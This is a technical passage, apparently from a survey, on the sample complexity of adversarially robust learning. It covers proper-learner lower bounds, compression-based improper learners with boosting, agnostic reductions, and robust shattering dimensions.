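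For $m = 1$, consider only the three classifiers that each fail on a single centre. Let the data be uniform over two of the three centres, so that the classifier that fails on the missing centre is perfect. If the learner's only training example is 0, it can discard the classifier that fails on 0, but the example does not determine whether the other centre in the data is 10 or 20. If the learner picks the classifier that fails on 20, its robust risk is zero when the other centre is 10 and one half when it is 20, which averages to $1/4$. Picking the classifier that fails on 10 gives the same average.

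For general $m$, the construction uses $3m$ centres and only the classifiers that fail on exactly $m$ of them. The data distribution is uniform over $2m$ centres chosen at random, so the classifier that fails on the other $m$ is perfect on this distribution.

Suppose the training set contains $s \le m$ different centres. Every support that includes them could have produced this training set with equal probability. An unseen centre therefore belongs to the support with probability

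$$\frac{2m-s}{3m-s} \;\ge\; \frac12,$$

and a centre in the training set certainly belongs to it. The learner must output a classifier that fails on $m$ centres. Each of these is in the support with probability at least one half, and if it is, it contributes $1/(2m)$ to the robust risk. The expected robust risk is at least

$$m\cdot\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{2m} = \frac14.$$

This is an average over supports, so for at least one fixed support the learner's expected risk is at least $1/4$. Let $q$ be the probability that its risk exceeds $1/8$. Risk is at most 1, so the expected risk is at most $q + (1-q)/8$, which gives $q \ge 1/7$. This published constant can be improved slightly. A classifier that fails on $m$ of the $3m$ centres has robust risk at most $1/2$ here, so the same calculation gives $q \ge 1/3$.

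### One class for all sample sizes

A class built for one value of $m$ makes learners fail only when they have at most $m$ examples. With many more, the sample covers the whole support, and the learner can choose the perfect classifier. To rule out every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for every positive integer $m$ into a single class.

Each value of $m$ gets its own block of $3m$ centres, and all perturbation sets in all blocks are disjoint. On the line, the first block could have the centres 0, 10 and 20, the second the centres 30, 40, …, 80, and so on. The classifiers of a block keep their private points in that block and now also output 0 at the centres of every other block. A learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong block, because that classifier is wrong on every example, even without an adversary.

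The extra zeros could have raised the VC dimension, but every pair of points still misses at least one pair of labels:

| Two points | Labels that never occur |
|---|---|
| Centres in the same block | 0 at one, 1 at the other |
| Centres in different blocks | 1 at both |
| Private points of the same classifier | 0 at one, 1 at the other |
| Private points of different classifiers | 0 at both |
| A centre and a private point in the same block | 0 at both |
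| A centre and a private point in different blocks | 1 at the centre, 0 at the private point |

All classifiers output 1 at every other point. The published proof is similar but omits the case where a centre and a private point are in the same block. The theorem still holds, because the only classifier that outputs 0 at the private point belongs to that block and outputs 1 at the block's centres.

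The joined class has VC dimension 1. For any proper learner and every $m$, block $m$ of the class has a distribution on which the learner fails with $m$ examples. Proper robust learning of this class therefore has infinite sample complexity whenever $\varepsilon \le 1/8$ and $\delta < 1/7$.

The distribution on which RERM fails depends on the number of examples. On any one of these distributions, the sample eventually includes every centre in the support, and RERM then makes no more errors. But no single number of examples is enough for all of these distributions.

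The theorem applies to any learner that outputs a classifier from the class, even one that minimises something other than the robust training error. Adding a penalty for complicated classifiers or replacing the error count with a smooth loss therefore does not help such a learner.

### How many perturbations the construction needs

The joined class needs perturbation sets of unbounded size because $m$ is unbounded. For a fixed $m$, finite perturbation sets are enough, and counting their elements gives a lower bound in terms of $k$.

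Take the full class on $m$ centres, with all $2^m$ classifiers. A centre needs one private point for each classifier that fails on it, which is half of them. If each perturbation set contains only its private points, then $k = 2^{m-1}$, and the VC dimension of the robust loss class is

$$m = 1 + \log_2 k.$$

The lower bound for proper learners uses only the classifiers that fail on exactly $m$ of $3m$ centres. Each centre then needs $\binom{3m-1}{m-1}$ private points, which is 1,001 for $m = 5$ and about 10 million for $m = 10$. For large $m$, the base-2 logarithm of this number is about $2.75m$, so $k$ perturbations are enough to defeat every proper learner that has up to about $0.36\log_2 k$ examples.

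This is a small number of examples when $k$ is a thousand, but realistic perturbation sets are far larger. The small greyscale images described earlier have up to $17^{784}$ alterations each, which is enough to allow $m = 1{,}100$. So for some class of VC dimension 1 on these images, 1,100 examples are too few for any proper learner to reach even the modest target of a robust risk of $1/8$.

Montasser and colleagues note that a factor of $\log k$ is therefore sometimes necessary for proper learning, whatever the VC dimension. In 2019 they did not know whether a power of $\log k$ was enough for RERM or some other proper learner, because their bound for RERM grew like $k\log k$. The counting bound of order $d\log k$ on the robust loss class shows that a power of $\log k$ is enough.

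They do not work out how $\log k$ combines with $d$, but a direct derivation gives the product. Place $d$ copies of the full construction on separate parts of the input space. Let the new class contain every classifier that behaves like some member of the original class on each part, with an independent choice for each. A set that this class shatters can contain only one point from each part, so its VC dimension is $d$. The error patterns on different parts combine freely, and so the robust loss class shatters all

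$$d\,(1 + \log_2 k)$$

centres. With $d = 10$ and $k = 1{,}024$ this is 110 examples, while the counting argument allows at most 153.

By the same argument as for the integer sequences, training error can be far below the robust risk until the training set contains more than half of these centres. Uniform convergence therefore needs at least on the order of $d\log k$ examples in the worst case, so counting labellings more carefully cannot remove the logarithm.

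The same derivation works for proper learners, using $d$ copies of the class whose members fail on $m$ of $3m$ centres, with the data spread evenly over the copies. With $dm/2$ training examples, at least half of the copies receive no more than $m$. The expected robust risk is at least $1/4$ on each of those copies, so it is at least $1/8$ overall. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ comes from adding an example that every classifier gets right and giving it all but a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ of the probability, as in the lower bound for ordinary learning. Proper learners then need on the order of $d\log k/\varepsilon$ examples. Apart from the terms in $\delta$, the upper bound for RERM in the realizable setting is larger only by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

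### Why voting escapes

The proper learner fails because it must choose a classifier from the class, not because it lacks information. All examples in the hard distributions have label 1, so the classifier that always outputs 1 is perfect and requires no data. As in the integer example, this constant classifier is not in the class, so only an improper learner can output it.

A learner can make the same predictions without knowing this trick by taking a majority vote. For example, the three classifiers whose single private points are 0.4, 10.2 and 20.1 each have a robust error, but only the first outputs 0 at 0.4, so the other two outvote it. The same happens at 10.2 and 20.1, so the vote outputs 1 everywhere on the block. Any three different classifiers from one block would work, because no two share a private point.

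When $m = 5$, there are 15 centres, and each classifier fails on five. If the training set contains five different centres, 252 classifiers have no robust training error. A classifier picked at random from these fails on any given unseen centre with probability one half, but it mislabels any particular private point with probability at most 1/252. The robust risk of a single classifier is high because the adversary has many points to search and needs only one mistake. A vote is wrong at a point only if about half of its classifiers are wrong at that same point.

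Montasser describes this in his 2026 preprint as a change in the order of two operations. For a single RERM classifier, one takes the worst perturbation of each example and then averages over training sets, and the result can stay above a positive constant however large the training sets are. For a vote, one averages over training sets at each perturbation and then takes the worst perturbation. In the realizable setting, this second quantity goes to zero for every class of finite VC dimension, without any dependence on $k$, so the lower bound of order $\log k$ does not apply to improper learners.

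### How far the example resembles classes used in practice

The perturbation sets in the joined class are ordinary balls, but its classifiers are unusual. Within its own block, each classifier outputs 0 only at isolated points scattered over distant balls, and no two classifiers share such a point. Halfspaces cannot isolate points in this way. When the adversary adds a vector from a bounded symmetric convex set, the robust loss class of halfspaces has VC dimension $p + 1$, and RERM learns them without a $\log k$ factor.

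That result depends on the shape of the perturbation sets. With an arbitrary perturbation map, the robust loss class of halfspaces can be as rich as that of the counterexample, even in the plane, where $d = 3$. In one example, $2^m$ points lie on a circle, one for each subset of $m$ inputs. For each point, some halfspace excludes it and contains all the others. Every input $x_i$ has the label 1, and $U(x_i)$ consists of the points whose subsets include $x_i$. The halfspace that excludes a point then makes robust errors on exactly the inputs in that point's subset, so the robust loss class shatters all $m$ inputs, with $k = 2^{m-1}$ as before. RERM can fail here if it chooses badly among the halfspaces that fit the training data. A better proper learner would choose a halfspace that contains the whole circle and so makes no robust errors, which means the example rules out uniform convergence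 but not proper learning.

Proper learning can fail even when mistakes at isolated points don't count. This matters because a real classifier is rarely wrong at a single point and right all around it. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) showed this failure in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, where they count an example as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a share $\rho$ of the ball around it. Their classifiers have private regions of positive volume in place of private points. All the classifiers are also wrong on one common region that takes up exactly a share $\rho$ of each ball, so a classifier's private region pushes its errors above the limit. For every $\rho$ below 1, this gives a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the relaxed loss.

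The private regions must still be tiny, because $2^{m-1}$ of them must fit into each ball without overlapping. For $m = 10$ there are 512, and in the construction of Raman and colleagues none takes up more than 1/1,024 of its ball. If a class limits how finely its members can divide a ball, it cannot fit this many regions when $m$ is large. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves a guarantee for a form of RERM, assuming a geometric regularity condition on the class and allowing some slack in the comparison.

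Hanneke and Shaeiri show that proper robust learning works if some member of the class can always match lopsided majority votes of other members. No member of the counterexample class can do this. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025), Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner allow slack and obtain an "almost proper" learner, whose output is similar to a member of the class.

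In 2019, Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks has a gap between proper and improper learning. Adversarial training normally ends with a single network of a fixed architecture, so it is a proper learner in the theorem's sense. A large network can draw complicated boundaries, but that alone does not show that the networks of a given architecture lack a harmless member, as the joined class does. Montasser and colleagues still suggested that researchers look beyond RERM to bagging and other ensemble methods. Montasser's 2026 preprint presents the theorem as a theoretical counterpart to the poor robust generalisation that Schmidt and colleagues measured on images. The theorem may explain some of that result, but early stopping improved robust accuracy while still returning a single network, so at least part of the poor generalisation has another cause.

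## The compression proof that every VC class can be learned robustly (2019)

In the same 2019 paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that, for every perturbation map, some improper learner can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension. Their learner runs RERM on small parts of the data and outputs a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Their bound on the number of examples has the dual VC dimension $d^*$ as a factor, so it is exponential in $d$ in the worst case.

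### Why compression suits the robust loss

The proof uses sample compression, in which a learner rebuilds its classifier from $s$ of its $m$ training examples. The standard error bound for such learners carries over to robust errors almost word for word, because each of the $m^s$ ordered choices of $s$ examples still determines one classifier, and the other examples are still fresh data for it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice whose classifier makes no robust error on the training set gives a robust risk of at most

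$$\frac{s\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-s}.$$

The number of perturbations in $U(x)$ does not affect this argument, because a fixed classifier is either robustly correct on an example or not. The argument covers only $m^s$ classifiers, so it works even if the robust loss class has infinite VC dimension.

The hard part is finding a classifier that correctly labels every perturbation of all $m$ training examples but depends on only a few of those examples. RERM on the whole training set meets the first condition but not the second.

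For ordinary errors, *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) had given a suitable scheme for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of examples it keeps depends on $d$ and $d^*$ but not on $m$, which settled a question Littlestone and Warmuth had asked roughly thirty years earlier. Montasser and colleagues modified an algorithmically efficient variant of this scheme from *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi, 2018).

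### Classifiers from small subsets

The classical bounds give a sample size $n$ of order $d$ that suffices for every distribution that some classifier in $H$ fits perfectly. If $n$ examples are drawn from such a distribution, then with positive probability every classifier in $H$ that is consistent with them has ordinary error below $1/3$. No $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ factor enters $n$ because the target error is the constant $1/3$ rather than $\varepsilon$.

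The learner runs RERM on every subset of $n$ training examples. The resulting set of classifiers, $\hat H$, has at most $\binom{m}{n} \le (em/n)^n$ members, and $n$ training examples are enough to specify each one. This step contributes a factor of $d$ to the final bound.

Each classifier in $\hat H$ is robustly right on the $n$ examples it was trained on but may fail on the others. For example, let the inputs 0, 10, 20 and 30 all have label 1, and let the adversary move an input by up to 1. The class has four classifiers, which output 1 everywhere except at 0.4, 10.2, 20.1 and 30.3 respectively. The training set consists of 0, 10 and 20. Suppose RERM returns the classifier that fails at 10.2 when trained on 0 alone, the one that fails at 20.1 when trained on 10 alone, and the one that fails at 0.4 when trained on 20 alone. With $n=1$, these three classifiers make up $\hat H$, and none is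 robustly right on the whole training set.

### From infinitely many perturbations to finitely many

A vote is robustly correct on the training set if it correctly labels every point in $U(x_1),\dots,U(x_m)$. The learner therefore replaces the training set with all these perturbations, each labeled the same as its original example. If a point lies in several perturbation sets, the learner assigns it to the first example that can produce it. The labels cannot conflict in the realizable setting, because some classifier in $H$ is correct on all the perturbations.

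The enlarged set is usually infinite, so a boosting algorithm cannot keep a weight on every point. But two perturbations are interchangeable if each classifier in $\hat H$ is either right on both or wrong on both, since any vote over $\hat H$ then gets both right or both wrong. The learner keeps one representative from each group of interchangeable perturbations. In the illustration, the three intervals reduce to four representatives: the private points 0.4, 10.2 and 20.1, and a single point for all the rest, where every classifier is right.

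Sauer's lemma bounds the number of representatives $Q$, with points and classifiers exchanged. The points produce at most $(e|\hat H|/d^*)^{d^*}$ different patterns of outputs on the classifiers in $\hat H$. Turning outputs into right and wrong can at most double this, because a point's label is either 0 or 1. (The published proof leaves out the doubling, which makes no difference to the result.) Hence

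$$\ln Q \;\le\; d^*\ln\frac{e|\hat H|}{d^*} + \ln 2,$$

and since $\ln|\hat H|$ is at most of order $d\log(m/d)$, $\ln Q$ is at most of order $d\,d^*\log(m/d)$.

With $m = 1{,}000$, $n = d = 10$ and $d^* = 10$, the bound on $Q$ is about $10^{229}$. Raising $d^*$ to $2{,}047$ gives a bound with about 42,000 digits. The size of $Q$ and the roughly $m^d$ calls to RERM make this learner impossible to run, but the number of examples it needs depends at most on the logarithm of $Q$.

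### Boosting over the representatives

Boosting combines many moderately accurate classifiers into a vote that is right everywhere. It requires that, for every weighting of the representatives, some available classifier has weighted error below $1/3$.

To find one, we draw $n$ representatives at random according to the weights. By the choice of $n$, there is a draw for which every classifier in $H$ consistent with it has weighted error below $1/3$. We take the classifier in $\hat H$ that RERM trained on the examples these $n$ perturbations came from, adding other training examples if there are fewer than $n$. This classifier is correct on all perturbations of its training examples, including the $n$ in the draw, so its weighted error is below $1/3$.

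The robust proof differs from the ordinary one at this step because a compression scheme may keep only training examples, and a perturbation is generally not one. Since RERM is correct on all of $U(x)$ whenever $x$ is in its training set, the scheme can keep the original example in place of any of its perturbations. In the illustration, if all the weight is on 0.4, the original is 0. Training RERM on 0 gives a classifier that is correct on the whole interval from −1 to 1.

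The boosting algorithm, called α-Boost, starts with weight $1/Q$ on every representative. In each round it picks a classifier with weighted error below $1/3$ and multiplies the weights of the representatives it gets right by $e^{-2\alpha}$, so that later rounds concentrate on the others. The total weight shrinks in every round by a factor of at most $\exp(-\tfrac23(1-e^{-2\alpha}))$. After $T$ rounds, a representative that $c$ of the classifiers get right has weight $e^{-2\alpha c}/Q$, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and using $1-e^{-2\alpha}\ge 2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ gives

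$$\frac{c}{T} \;\ge\; \frac23(1-\alpha) - \frac{\ln Q}{2\alpha T}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/12$ and $T = 108\ln Q$, the right-hand side is $11/18 - 1/18 = 5/9$. At least $5/9$ of the classifiers are therefore right at every representative, and hence at every perturbation of every training example, so the majority vote makes no robust error on the training set.

The vote depends on $T$ groups of $n$ training examples. Since $T$ is of order $\ln Q$, the compression size is

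$$nT = O\big(d^2\,d^*\log(m/d)\big).$$

One factor of $d$ comes from the number of examples used to train each classifier, and the remaining $d\,d^*\log(m/d)$ comes from the number of rounds. This already proves that every VC class is robustly learnable, but the bound is large. With $d = d^* = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 25 million examples, ignoring constants and $\delta$.

### Thinning the vote

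The next step shortens the list of $T$ classifiers with a sampling argument from Moran and Yehudayoff. The argument again swaps the roles of points and classifiers: each input $z$ defines a function that takes a classifier $h$ to $h(z)$, and the class of all these functions has VC dimension $d^*$ by definition. If we draw $N$ of the $T$ classifiers at random, with $N$ of order $d^*/\gamma^2$, then by uniform convergence there is a positive probability that, for every $z$ at once, the share of drawn classifiers that output 1 at $z$ is within $\gamma$ of the share in the full list.

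At each perturbation, at least $5/9$ of the classifiers in the full list are correct. Since $5/9 - 1/18 = 1/2$, any $\gamma$ below $1/18$ ensures that a majority of the drawn classifiers are also correct at each perturbation. Some choice of $N = O(d^*)$ classifiers therefore has a majority vote with no robust errors on the training set, and the learner outputs such a vote.

A plain union bound over the representatives would have required about $\ln Q$ classifiers, no fewer than boosting had produced. Uniform convergence exploits the fact that the patterns at different points are related, and so it replaces $d\,d^*\log(m/d)$ with $d^*$. The compression size falls to

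$$nN = O(d\,d^*).$$

$Q$ no longer appears. It only had to be finite so that boosting would end. In the ordinary setting, Moran and Yehudayoff get the initial weighting of classifiers from von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about zero-sum games, instead of from boosting.

### The resulting bound

Putting $s = O(d\,d^*)$ into the compression bound gives a robust risk of order $(d\,d^*\log m + \log(1/\delta))/m$. The $\log m$ factor comes from specifying which examples are kept, as is usual in compression bounds. Their order matters because the learner uses it to determine which $n$ of them trained which classifier. Moran and Yehudayoff instead keep an unordered set and record the grouping in about $s\log s$ extra bits. This does not improve the bound here, because up to $(em/s)^s$ sets and $s^s$ groupings give up to $(em)^s$ combinations.

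The proof also can't use stable compression, which removes the logarithm in some ordinary problems. Deleting a training example that the vote does not use can change the representatives and their weights, so boosting may produce a different vote.

Solving for $m$ gives the theorem. In the realizable setting, for every class and every perturbation map,

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

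examples are enough. By Assouad's bound on $d^*$, this is at most $2^{O(d)}\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ plus the term in $\delta$.

Ignoring constants, for $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the formula gives about 92,000 examples if $d^* = 10$ and about 30 million if $d^* = 2{,}047$, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning. The true constants are much larger than 1. The ghost-sample bound gives $n = 490$ for $d = 10$, and $\gamma = 1/18$ makes $N$ at least $324\,d^*$ times the constant in uniform convergence. Even if that constant is 1 and $d^* = 10$, the scheme keeps about 1.6 million examples, and the training set must be larger than that for the theorem to guarantee anything.

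The theorem covers the class on which every proper learner fails. That class has $d = 1$ and $d^* = 3$, the largest value that Assouad's bound allows. Three classifiers from three different blocks show that $d^*$ reaches 3, because they produce all eight patterns of outputs. All three output 1 at an ordinary point and 0 at a centre of a fourth block. At a centre of one of their own blocks, only the classifier from that block outputs 1, and at one of that classifier's private points, only it outputs 0. At $\varepsilon = 1/8$, the formula without constants and $\delta$ gives 76 examples, whereas a proper learner can fail at this accuracy however many examples it sees.

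### From realizable to agnostic

In the agnostic setting, $H$ may contain no classifier that is robustly right on the whole training set, in which case the scheme cannot start. Montasser and colleagues adapted a reduction that *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) used for problems with very many labels. In such problems, as in robust learning, uniform convergence can fail even though learning is possible, so empirical risk minimisation may not work.

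The learner first runs RERM on the full sample, which gives a classifier in $H$ with the fewest robust errors, and discards the examples on which that classifier errs. The classifier is robustly right on the remaining examples, $S'$. If the learner then finds any classifier that is robustly right on all of $S'$, that classifier can make robust errors only on the discarded examples, so it makes at most as many on the full sample as the best classifier in $H$.

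This last step depends on the loss having only two values, since a classifier cannot do worse on a discarded example than be wrong. David and colleagues constructed a learning problem with a three-valued loss that is learnable in the realizable setting but not in the agnostic setting.

The reduction uses any realizable robust learner as a black box to find a suitable classifier. Let $m_0$ be the number of examples that learner needs to achieve robust risk $1/3$ with probability $2/3$. For every weighting of $S'$, there are $m_0$ examples from $S'$ on which the learner outputs a classifier with weighted robust risk at most $1/3$. The reduction boosts these classifiers over the examples themselves, counting an example as correctly classified only if the classifier is right on all of its perturbations. With $\alpha = 1/8$, after $1 + 48\ln m$ rounds more than half of the classifiers are robustly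 right on each example in $S'$, so their majority vote is robustly right on all of $S'$.

The vote depends on about $48\,m_0\ln m$ training examples, which is where the first logarithm comes from. The second comes from the compression bound. Because the vote may now make errors on the full sample, the proof compares its training error with its robust risk by Hoeffding's inequality, for each of the $m^s$ ordered choices. The excess risk is at most of order

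$$\sqrt{\frac{s\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}} \quad\text{with } s \approx 48\,m_0\ln m,$$

which contains $\ln^2 m$. Solving for $m$ gives

$$O\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\frac{m_0}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

By the realizable theorem, $m_0$ is at most of order $d\,d^*\log(d\,d^*)$, which adds a third, smaller logarithm. In the running example with $d^* = 10$ and constants dropped, the bound is about 390 million examples, whereas ordinary agnostic learning needs 100,000.

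This learner need not be treated as a black box. Its compression scheme works on any sample that some member of $H$ fits robustly, so one can apply it directly to $S'$ and keep only $O(d\,d^*)$ examples. David and colleagues observe that, for ordinary errors too, a compression scheme for the realizable setting yields an agnostic one of equal size. Applying the scheme directly gives an excess risk of order $\sqrt{d\,d^*\log m/m}$, apart from the term in $\delta$. This bound has a single logarithm, and the running example needs about 9 million examples.

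With the black-box version, any better realizable learner immediately improves the agnostic bound. Montasser used it this way in 2026, which is why his agnostic bound still has a squared logarithm.

### A bounded number of perturbations

If every $U(x)$ has at most $k$ members, the enlarged training set has at most $mk$ points, and $\ln Q$ is at most $\ln(mk)$. The dual dimension then plays no part in the number of boosting rounds. If the learner stops before thinning, the compression size is $O(d\log(mk))$, and in the realizable setting

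$$O\!\left(\frac{d\log k}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\log k}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log^2\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + \frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples are enough. The agnostic reduction turns this into $d\log k/\varepsilon^2$ up to further logarithms.

The compression bound was a large improvement in 2019, when the existing bound grew like $k\log k$. But the counting bound for RERM has the same factor $d\log k$ and fewer other logarithms. With $d = 10$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the compression formula gives about 109,000 examples and the RERM formula gives about 32,000.

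Thinning is worthwhile when $d^*$ is smaller than $\log(mk)$. If $d^* = 2{,}047$ and $k = 1{,}000$, skipping it is much better, since the thinned vote needs about 30 million examples. For the small greyscale images with $17^{784}$ alterations, $\log k$ is about 2,200, which is close to the largest possible $d^*$ for $d = 10$, so the vote needs a similar number of examples with or without thinning.

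### What the theorem left open

Among bounds that hold for every perturbation map, the only general lower bound was the one from ordinary learning, of order $d/\varepsilon$. The upper bound was larger by a factor of $d^*$ and a logarithmic factor. For halfspaces, the lower bound grows as $d$ and the upper bound roughly as $d^2$, and for the worst classes the gap is exponential in $d$.

The factor $d^*$ comes from describing the vote by a small set of examples. A learner can generalize well without such a description, so the proof gives no reason to think the factor is necessary. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on $d$ could become linear, either through a new analysis of their learner or with a different improper learner.

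They also hoped that progress on compression itself would help. Floyd and Warmuth had conjectured in 1995 that every class of VC dimension $d$ has a compression scheme of size $O(d)$ for ordinary errors. Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme has size exponential in $d$ in the worst case, and for a decade nobody improved on it for general classes. In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) claim a scheme that keeps $O(d^2\log^2 d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2 d)$ extra bits. They report that an AI system found the proof autonomously.

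Their scheme avoids $d^*$ by describing the voting classifiers indirectly. It fixes an order on $H$ in advance and keeps a set of training inputs without their labels. For each labelling of those inputs that $H$ can produce, the earliest classifier that produces it becomes a candidate for the vote. Another $O(d\log d)$ labelled examples determine the candidates' weights.

It isn't obvious how to do this for robust errors. The inputs that separate good candidates from bad ones would have to include perturbations, and a kept training example $x$ does not determine which member of $U(x)$ to use. The 2019 proof avoids this problem because RERM's predictor is correct on all of $U(x)$. Even if the new scheme carried over, the compression bound would give about $d^2\log^2 d/\varepsilon$ examples with a further logarithm, which would remove the exponential but still be well above $d/\varepsilon$.

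Nobody knew whether the logarithmic factor was necessary either. Hanneke had removed the corresponding factor in ordinary learning, and no lower bound showed that improper robust learners needed one.

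## Measures of difficulty for a fixed set of perturbations (2019–2022)

A finite VC dimension $d$ is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. In the earlier case where $U(x)$ is the whole input space, one example suffices even if $H$ contains every possible classifier and $d$ is infinite. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, add a more natural case, in which the inputs are infinitely long lists of numbers, the classifiers are halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and the adversary may change every coordinate except, say, the first ten.

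Again $d$ is infinite but, as with finitely many coordinates, a halfspace is robust only if it ignores every coordinate the adversary can corrupt. The learner can therefore delete all but the first ten coordinates and learn an ordinary halfspace in ten dimensions, which takes on the order of $10/\varepsilon$ examples.

So when $H$ and $U$ are both fixed, $d$ can overstate the difficulty without limit, and a better measure has to take $U$ into account.

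### Two ways to shatter perturbation sets

Montasser and colleagues proposed two candidate measures in 2019. The first, written $\mathrm{VC}_U$ here, is the largest $n$ for which there are inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ such that, for every list of labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, some classifier in $H$ outputs $y_i$ on all of $U(x_i)$ for every $i$. This means $H$ has to shatter whole perturbation sets instead of single points.

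For intervals on the line and shifts of up to 0.5, $\mathrm{VC}_U = 2$, the same as $d$. The inputs 0 and 3 attain this value because an interval can cover both of their perturbation sets, either one alone, or neither. If the class contains all classifiers and $U(x)$ is the whole space, $\mathrm{VC}_U = 1$, because any two inputs have the same perturbation set and so cannot get different labels.

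For halfspaces and Euclidean balls of radius $\rho$, $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is a classical quantity, the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\rho$, and it can be far below $d$. Take halfspaces through the origin with weights $w$ of length 1, inputs of length at most $A$, and labels $\pm1$. A halfspace is right on the whole ball around $x$ only if $y\langle w,x\rangle \ge \rho$. If the class shatters $n$ balls, then for every list of signs there is a $w$ with

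$$n\rho \;\le\; \sum_i y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle \;\le\; \Big\|\sum_i y_ix_i\Big\|.$$

The square of the right-hand side, averaged over random signs, is $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2 \le nA^2$. So $n \le A^2/\rho^2$, however many coordinates the inputs have. For $A=1$ and $\rho=0.2$, this bound is 25.

The second measure, the robust shattering dimension $\mathrm{RS}_U$, uses pairs of inputs. It is the largest $n$ for which there are pairs $(a_1,b_1),\dots,(a_n,b_n)$ such that

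- the adversary can turn $a_i$ and $b_i$ into the same point $z_i$, for every $i$; and
- for every list of labels, some classifier in $H$ outputs 0 on all of $U(a_i)$ wherever $y_i=0$, and 1 on all of $U(b_i)$ wherever $y_i=1$.

The two measures differ on the class containing only the thresholds at 1.2 and 1.6 when the adversary can shift a number by up to 0.5. The thresholds disagree only between 1.2 and 1.6, an interval too narrow to contain a perturbation set, so $\mathrm{VC}_U = 0$. However, the adversary can turn both $a=1$ and $b=1.8$ into 1.4, while the threshold at 1.6 outputs 0 on all of $a$'s perturbation set, $[0.5, 1.5]$, and the threshold at 1.2 outputs 1 on all of $b$'s, $[1.3, 2.3]$, so $\mathrm{RS}_U = 1$.

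In general $\mathrm{VC}_U \le \mathrm{RS}_U \le d$. The first inequality holds because one can take $a_i=b_i$, and the second because $H$ shatters the shared points $z_i$.

### A lower bound from shared perturbations

Montasser and colleagues proved that robust learning needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{RS}_U + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mathrm{RS}_U + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

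examples in the realizable and agnostic settings. The realizable proof follows the lower bound for ordinary learning, with pairs of inputs in place of single points. For each pair, a coin flip decides whether the data contain $a_i$ with label 0 or $b_i$ with label 1. If the training set contains no example from a pair, the learner still has to give the shared point $z_i$ some label, and the adversary always presents $z_i$. The learner is then wrong with probability at least one half, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

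In the agnostic version, both examples of each of the $n$ pairs occur, one with probability $(1+\alpha)/(2n)$ and the other with probability $(1-\alpha)/(2n)$. A coin flip decides which is more common. No classifier can be robustly right on both, so the best one is right on the more common example of each pair, and each wrong choice adds $\alpha/n$ to the robust error. Detecting a bias of $\alpha$ takes about $1/\alpha^2$ draws from each pair, so with $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon$, the total is about $n/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

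$\mathrm{VC}_U$ is the smaller of the two, so it also gives a lower bound, but it can be zero when learning is impossible. Montasser and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pairs of balls that touch at a single point. For example, on the number line with shifts of up to 1, the inputs 0 and 2 have perturbation sets $[-1,1]$ and $[1,3]$, which share only the point 1. The sets for 10 and 12 share only 11, and so on for infinitely many pairs. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 on the left interval of each pair and 0 on the right, except at the touching points, where the class includes every combination of labels.

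No perturbation set can get both labels, so $\mathrm{VC}_U = 0$. But a classifier that outputs 1 at a touching point is correct on the whole left interval, and one that outputs 0 there is correct on the whole right interval. The robust shattering dimension is therefore infinite, and no number of examples is enough for robust learning. Ordinary learning on these inputs would need no examples, because the labels of 0, 2, 10, 12 and the rest are the same for every classifier in the class.

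The 2019 results left open whether a finite $\mathrm{RS}_U$ is also sufficient. The upper bound depended on $d$ and $d^*$, which can both be infinite when learning is easy.

### Learners that know U only at the training inputs

The 2022 paper first explains why existing learners could not close this gap. It calls a learner local if the learner has full access to the class $H$ but has access to $U$ only through the perturbation sets of its training inputs. The 2019 compression learner is local, and so is adversarial training, which perturbs only training images.

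Montasser and colleagues constructed a class on which every local learner fails for some $U$. The inputs can be arranged in columns of three points. Every classifier in the class outputs 1 at the top point and 0 at the bottom point of each column, and every combination of labels occurs at the middle points. In each column, a coin flip determines which one of the top and bottom points the adversary can move to the middle.

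Let the data be uniform over the top and bottom points of $3m$ columns. After $m$ examples, at least $2m$ columns are unseen, and in those a local learner knows nothing about the coin. Whatever label it gives the middle point, it is robustly wrong with probability one half on the one example that can reach the middle. Each example has probability $1/(6m)$, so the expected robust risk is at least

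$$2m\cdot\frac{1}{6m}\cdot\frac12 = \frac16.$$

A learner that knows $U$ everywhere needs no data. It checks which of the two outer points can be perturbed to the middle point and gives the middle point the same label.

The middle points make $d$ infinite here. This is necessary because the compression learner, though local, succeeds for every $U$ when $d$ is finite. The theorem shows that no local learner can be optimal for every class and perturbation map, but it does not show that adversarial training discards useful information for a network of fixed size and finite VC dimension. Randomized smoothing is one practical method that does use the perturbations of a test input. It bases its prediction on many randomly perturbed copies of that input.

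### The global one-inclusion graph

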